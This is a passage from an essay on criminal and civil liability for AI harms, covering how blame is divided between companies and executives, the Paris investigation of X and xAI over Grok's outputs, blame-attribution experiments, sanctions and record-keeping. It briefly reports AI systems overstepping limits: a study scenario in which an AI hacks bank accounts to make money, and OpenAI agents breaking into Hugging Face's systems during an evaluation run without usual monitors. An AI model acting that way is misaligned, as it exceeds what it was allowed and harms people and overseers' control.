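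Slabe could reply that no precautions are reasonable if the company has authorised the conduct they are meant to prevent. That is probably right, but the rule should be explicit in the law. A company should lose the defence if its behaviour policy called for or expressly permitted the conduct that caused the harm, but keep it if its staff had tried to prevent the harm and failed.

Even with that change, "failure to prevent" would be too mild a description of the worst cases. British prosecutors can already charge a company with bribery itself if they can attribute a senior person's guilt to it, and with failure to prevent bribery if they cannot. A law on AI could likewise have a graver offence for companies whose systems show that they chose the harm. Productivity Partners suggests how prosecutors might prove such an offence without a guilty individual, although they would have to persuade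 a criminal court to accept reasoning that judges have so far used in a civil case.

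## Dividing blame and punishment between a company and its members

If a law bases guilt on faults in a company's systems, a court can convict the company without naming anyone who works there. This may spare the people who made the decisions. Thompson points out that if we hold only the organization responsible, we either blame all its members equally or excuse them all, whatever each of them did. Whether a company's guilt reduces its members' blame depends on whether there is a fixed amount of blame to divide between the company and them.

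### Sharing a bill and sharing blame

On one view, every harm comes with a fixed amount of blame, so blaming the company more leaves less blame for its staff. This seems natural because people say things like "she was 30% responsible". Robert Nozick rejected the idea in 1974, writing that responsibility is not a bucket that empties as we hand it out. In 2021 the philosopher Alex Kaiserman named it the "pie fallacy". On the opposing view, each party can be fully to blame. If two people plan and commit a murder together, each is fully to blame for it, and they would not deserve less blame if a third person had joined them.

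Compensation does have a fixed total, which is divided among those responsible. Suppose a chatbot's advice injures a girl, and her treatment costs £90,000. Two executives had read a warning about this kind of advice and approved the launch anyway. A court divides the cost between them and the company. If the court then learns that a third executive also read the warning and approved the launch, it divides the same £90,000 among four parties instead of three.

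| | First division | Second division | Blame, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | £60,000 | £60,000 | 7 |
| First executive | £15,000 | £10,000 | 8 |
| Second executive | £15,000 | £10,000 | 8 |
| Third executive | £0 | £10,000 | 8 |
| Total | £90,000 | £90,000 | No meaningful total |

The payments have to add up to £90,000 because that is what the girl lost. If all four parties paid the full cost, she would receive £360,000. The blame scores are invented, since nobody can measure blame this finely, but they don't have to add up to a fixed total. Each describes how badly one party behaved, so discovering the third executive doesn't make the decision of the first two any better.

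A company's payment can reduce how much money its members owe. If the company pays the whole £90,000, the girl can't collect it again from the executives, although the company might try to recover some of it from them. The payment does not settle whether they owe her an explanation or should keep their jobs.

Punishment is harder to divide, because a fine on a company affects some members much more than others. A woman who owns all of a six-person firm effectively pays the firm's fine herself, so a judge who also fines her personally punishes her twice for one decision and should take that into account. A middle manager at Meta, by contrast, would hardly feel a fine on the company.

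Other people's conduct can also reduce a person's blame by leaving them less free or less well informed. For example, a boss might threaten to sack an engineer, or a lawyer might give a manager a false assurance. The excuse is the threat or the false assurance, not the number of people involved. An employee who blames the company therefore still has to explain how it pressured or misinformed them.

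### The Paris investigation of X and xAI

French law explicitly adopts the second view. Under the Penal Code, a company can be guilty of an offence that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf, and its guilt does not rule out that of the individuals involved. Prosecutors in Paris have asked for both companies and individuals to be treated as suspects in a case about Elon Musk's social network X and his AI company xAI, which makes X's built-in chatbot, Grok.

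*Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in January 2025 a member of parliament, Éric Bothorel, and a cybersecurity director in the French civil service complained about changes to X's algorithm. The prosecutors formally opened a criminal investigation that July. In November they began looking into French-language posts in which Grok questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Around the new year, Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children at users' request, and the prosecutors added these to the investigation.

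Officers searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. The prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, to interviews on 20 April as X's "de facto and de jure" managers, but neither attended. Bernama's *France Opens Judicial Probe into Musk and X After Interview No-Show* (2026) notes that the interviews were voluntary.

On 6 May the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges. The chief prosecutor, Laure Beccuau (2026), announced the next day that her office was asking the judges to place X Corp, X.AI Holdings Corp, X AI, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. Her statement lists nine sets of alleged offences, which cover four subjects:

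- **Sexual images**: complicity in possessing sexual images of minors and in distributing them as an organised group, and publishing AI-generated sexual content that depicts people without their consent.
- **Holocaust denial**: disputing crimes against humanity, with Grok's help.
- **Private data**: collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means, processing it without proper security, and violating the secrecy of electronic messages.
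- **The platform**: fraudulently extracting data from a computer system and falsifying how one operates, both as an organised group, and running an online platform to enable illegal transactions.

None of the allegations has been proved. Investigating judges can place someone under formal investigation if there is serious or consistent evidence that the person may have taken part in an offence, and they can later drop the case. If suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). X denies wrongdoing and has called the allegations "baseless", and Musk called the search a "political attack".

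Noude (2026, *Elon Musk*) reported in late August that, in a book due out that September, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. Brousse also led the inquiry in which police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, as he got off a plane near Paris in 2024. Prosecutors find it much harder to question an executive who stays in the United States.

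Beccuau's statement does not match the offences to the five names, which a court would eventually have to do. Yaccarino left X before the Auschwitz posts and the flood of images, so she could be held responsible for those only if one of her earlier decisions helped cause them. She was in charge when the complaints about the algorithm began. Musk controlled X throughout, but French law requires an accomplice to have helped knowingly. Quartz (2026) reports allegations that he and X knew people were using Grok to produce Holocaust denial and sexual images. Ignorance became a much weaker excuse once the images were in the news. X announced restrictions on 14 January, but later investigations found they didn't fully work.

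In one related case, American states have sued only companies. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that Oregon and Virginia filed separate suits on 23 November. Oregon's suit names only SpaceX, now xAI's parent, and three affiliated companies. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleges that they "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". The company replied that people who tried to make such images had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked to get around its safeguards. xAI had already sued a user it accused of doing this, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

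A user who deliberately makes a sexual image of a child may be fully to blame for it, but the company is still responsible for its own failure if it left out an obvious safeguard. The company's other reply, that it promptly tightened Grok's protections when it learned of the misuse, is more relevant because it is about what the company did.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Jurors and journalists may treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided, even if philosophers don't, and an AI system is one more candidate for a share. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money. The system did so by hacking bank accounts, which the user had not asked for. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. They also rated the AI as much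 more of a cause, at 80.4 against 42.2 for the user. One in five mentioned the AI's autonomy when explaining their answers.

The story had only two characters, so participants could not blame the company that built an AI that would rob banks. High ratings for the AI may partly reflect blame for the company.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) uses a setup closer to a trial. Each scenario includes an AI system and three people or companies that the law could hold liable. The researchers compare how mock jurors divide fault before and after the AI is removed from the list of those who can receive it. Because the percentages in a verdict must add up to 100, the AI's share then has to go to those still on the list.

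How jurors reassign a chatbot's share of the fault can determine whether an injured user gets any compensation. In many American states, an injured person who is more than half at fault gets nothing. Suppose jurors would assign 30% of the fault to a chatbot, 30% to its maker and 40% to the user it injured. If they divide the chatbot's 30% between the maker and the user in proportion to their own shares, the maker ends up with about 43% and the user with 57%, so the user gets nothing. If they assign it all to the maker, the maker has 60% of the fault and pays 60% of the loss. The second method is usually fairer, because the maker built and tested the chatbot.

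Earlier experiments summarised in the same paper had mixed results. In one, people read stories based on real AI failures. When a story involved a moral violation, they judged the AI more harshly, but not the people and the organization responsible for it. In another, people blamed a human, a group and a robot run by AI about equally. Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more, so the participants evidently distinguished blame from responsibility for payment.

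Studies of managers and companies are more worrying. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, published in 2022, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Participants were also less inclined to hold the company responsible, even though a company chooses its algorithm as much as it chooses its recruiters.

In a 2012 experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, one player could decide how to divide 20 points among four people or leave the choice to a second player. The options were an equal split and an unfair one that gave the two players nine points each and the other two people one each. One of those other two could then pay to punish others. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, the punishment fell mainly on the second player, and the first mostly escaped it.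 In a 2022 laboratory experiment by Till Feier and colleagues, decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

These are small, low-stakes games, and they show how people assign blame, not how they should. But they suggest that executives who act through a subordinate or an AI system are more likely to escape blame than they should be. Investigators should therefore ask who delegated the decision as well as who carried it out.

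### Whom each punishment reaches

Even a court that divides blame perfectly may hurt the wrong people, because most punishments for companies spread to others.

| Sanction | Who feels it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Shareholders, then perhaps staff and customers | Easy to impose and adjust | The people who decided may pay nothing |
| Monitor or compliance order | Managers, who lose some control | Changes how the company works | Expensive, and can become a paper exercise |
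| Withdrawal of a model | The company and everyone who relies on the model | Removes the source of the harm | Hurts customers who did nothing wrong |
| Ban on an officer | The officer | Stops the same person doing it elsewhere | A banned person may keep informal power |
| Prison | The officer or employee, and their family | The strongest personal deterrent | Needs the most proof |
| Dissolution | Everyone at the company | Ends a company that exists to do harm | Destroys innocent people's jobs |

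Before SpaceX sold shares to the public, it warned in its prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of the inquiries into Grok's images (Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026)). By August it had set aside $354 million for probable losses in litigation of all kinds (MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026)). New shareholders will bear part of the cost of decisions made before they invested, but they had been warned and could pay less for the shares or not buy them.

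Fines may also be too small to deter. If a bad rule would earn a company £10 million and it has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed £50 million to make breaking the law unprofitable on average. A company worth £30 million cannot pay that. The legal scholar John Coffee called this the deterrence trap in 1981, and one of his remedies was a fine paid in new shares. A company with 100 million shares might give five million more to a fund for victims. The existing owners' stake would fall to about 95%, and the company would keep its cash for wages. Executives who hold shares would also lose money, including any who had nothing to do with the rule.

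Regulators have made companies destroy models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting a model takes away what the company gained by its wrongdoing, but it doesn't punish the model. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that an AI system has no career or professional standing to lose. The consequences therefore fall on the people and institutions around it.

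A ban or a prison sentence is easier to direct at particular people. British courts can disqualify someone from running a company for up to 15 years, which would be a serious loss to an executive but almost none to the company's cleaners. Volkswagen managers were sentenced to prison, but only after years of investigation.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is often cited as a warning against punishments that destroy a company. A jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and it had to give up auditing public companies. Most of its tens of thousands of employees had never worked on Enron. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

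If several departments approved a harmful chatbot rule, a court would probably need more than one of these measures. It could order the company to change the rule and pay the victims. It could also ban an executive who knew of the danger and kept the rule, but it would first have to identify that executive.

### Making the company investigate itself

The Australian legal scholar Brent Fisse and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed making the company do much of this work. In *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993), they argue that both companies and individuals should answer for corporate crime, and that a company's own disciplinary system can help. In outline:

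1. Prosecutors prove that the company committed the forbidden act.
2. The court orders the company to find out who was responsible, discipline them, repair its procedures and report back.
3. The court examines the report.
4. If the company has done the job properly, it avoids the severest penalties. If it has not, the court punishes it for that failure.

A company has great advantages in investigating and disciplining its own members. It knows who attended a meeting and can interview them the next morning, and it can demote someone without proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A court can then judge the company by how it responded to the wrongdoing, which avoids the difficulty of proving what the company originally intended. Fisse called this basis for blame *reactive fault*.

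But a company that does wrong deliberately should still be punished, even if it responds well afterwards. If a company chose to let its chatbot flirt with children, sacking three people and writing an excellent report would justify only a smaller penalty.

Scapegoating is a more serious danger. The managers who run the investigation have an incentive to blame someone more junior, and a junior employee who needs a reference may not argue. Fisse and Braithwaite recognized this danger. It would be acute at Meta if a court ordered a report on who had rejected parental controls for the AI companions, because the investigators would be judging an alleged decision by Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholders' votes and could have them dismissed.

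A company can also settle its own case in a way that harms people who have no say in it. In 2017 a Tesco subsidiary avoided a trial about overstated profits by agreeing to pay a £129 million penalty. The statement of facts that it agreed with prosecutors implicated three former executives. All three were later acquitted, two of them because the judge decided there was no case to answer.

Courts can reduce these risks by appointing an outsider to investigate anyone above a certain rank, letting accused employees see and answer the evidence, and being suspicious of any report that blames only junior staff. They could also punish the company more heavily if it turns out to have scapegoated someone. With those protections, the proposal seems better than a fine that leaves the public not knowing who did what.

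### Records that make later blame possible

Dividing blame fairly requires evidence from before the harm. DeBardeleben argues that an organization's liability has to take the form of preventive controls and evidence kept for later review, because otherwise it takes effect mainly after the damage. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July 2026. That record shows what the agents did, but investigators also need to know who decided to run the evaluation without OpenAI's usual monitors.

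A record of a behaviour policy could be quite short. For example:

- **Rule**: the chatbot may use romantic language with users aged 13 to 17.
- **Owner**: the head of companion products, who can change or withdraw the rule.
- **Drafted**: 2 March, by a policy writer, on the owner's instructions.
- **Read in full by**: a child-safety reviewer and a lawyer.
- **Objection**: 9 March, from the child-safety reviewer, who expects the rule to sexualise children.
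- **Decision**: 11 March. The owner keeps the rule because it should lengthen conversations.

This record shows that the owner was warned and went ahead. If the company had kept only the line about drafting, the policy writer would look like the culprit. The lawyer's position is still unclear, because the lawyer may have read the rule without approving it. The company should therefore also record what each reviewer was asked to decide.

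Publishing the rules also helps outsiders divide blame, because they can check whether a harmful reply followed a rule or broke one. They may be able to object to a rule before anyone is hurt. However, a company can publish admirable principles and give its raters different instructions. Meta was embarrassed by worked examples in an internal document. A regulator should therefore be able to compare the published rules with the raters' instructions.

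Some decisions never reach the official record, so investigators also depend on employees who speak up. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety, bias and other risks in Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The claim is unproven, but colleagues who read about such a case may keep quiet.

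Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has protected some employees of the largest AI developers when they report catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. A chatbot's romantic talk with children would not qualify. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, so it may not help someone who reports a cruel but lawful rule. A better law would protect anyone who reports a serious danger to users, even if the rule behind it is lawful.

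#### When records pass blame down

Careful records can also help senior people escape blame. An executive could demand a dangerous rule by phone, have a junior policy writer sign a form as its "owner", and later produce the form as evidence. The writer would then be in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for something they had little control over, as she found human operators of automated systems do. Britain's Senior Managers Regime partly avoids this by assigning written responsibilities to people at the top. AI companies should likewise name as a rule's owner only someone with the power and budget to change it, and should record who asked for the rule.

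Companies should also record the goals that senior people set. In experiments published in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to an AI system by setting it a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, at most 16% were honest. A vague goal lets a person get a dishonest result without asking for one. A company should therefore keep an instruction to "increase engagement with teenagers" on file with any rule that a junior employee wrote to achieve it.

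Reviewers can also protect themselves by objecting to every rule, so that an objection is on record whatever goes wrong. The owner soon stops reading the objections. A company can discourage this by asking objectors what change would satisfy them. It should also keep the file of objections out of the owner's control. DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an AI system's action should not be its only approver and auditor, and the same precaution makes sense for people.

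The hardest problem is that employees put themselves at risk by writing honest records if the company uses those records mainly to find someone to sack. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not fine them or suspend their licence for an inadvertent violation. Deliberate violations and crimes don't qualify. An AI company could make a similar promise to engineers who report having trained a model on the wrong version of a rule. The promise wouldn't cover an executive who read a warning about the rule and told the engineer to carry on.
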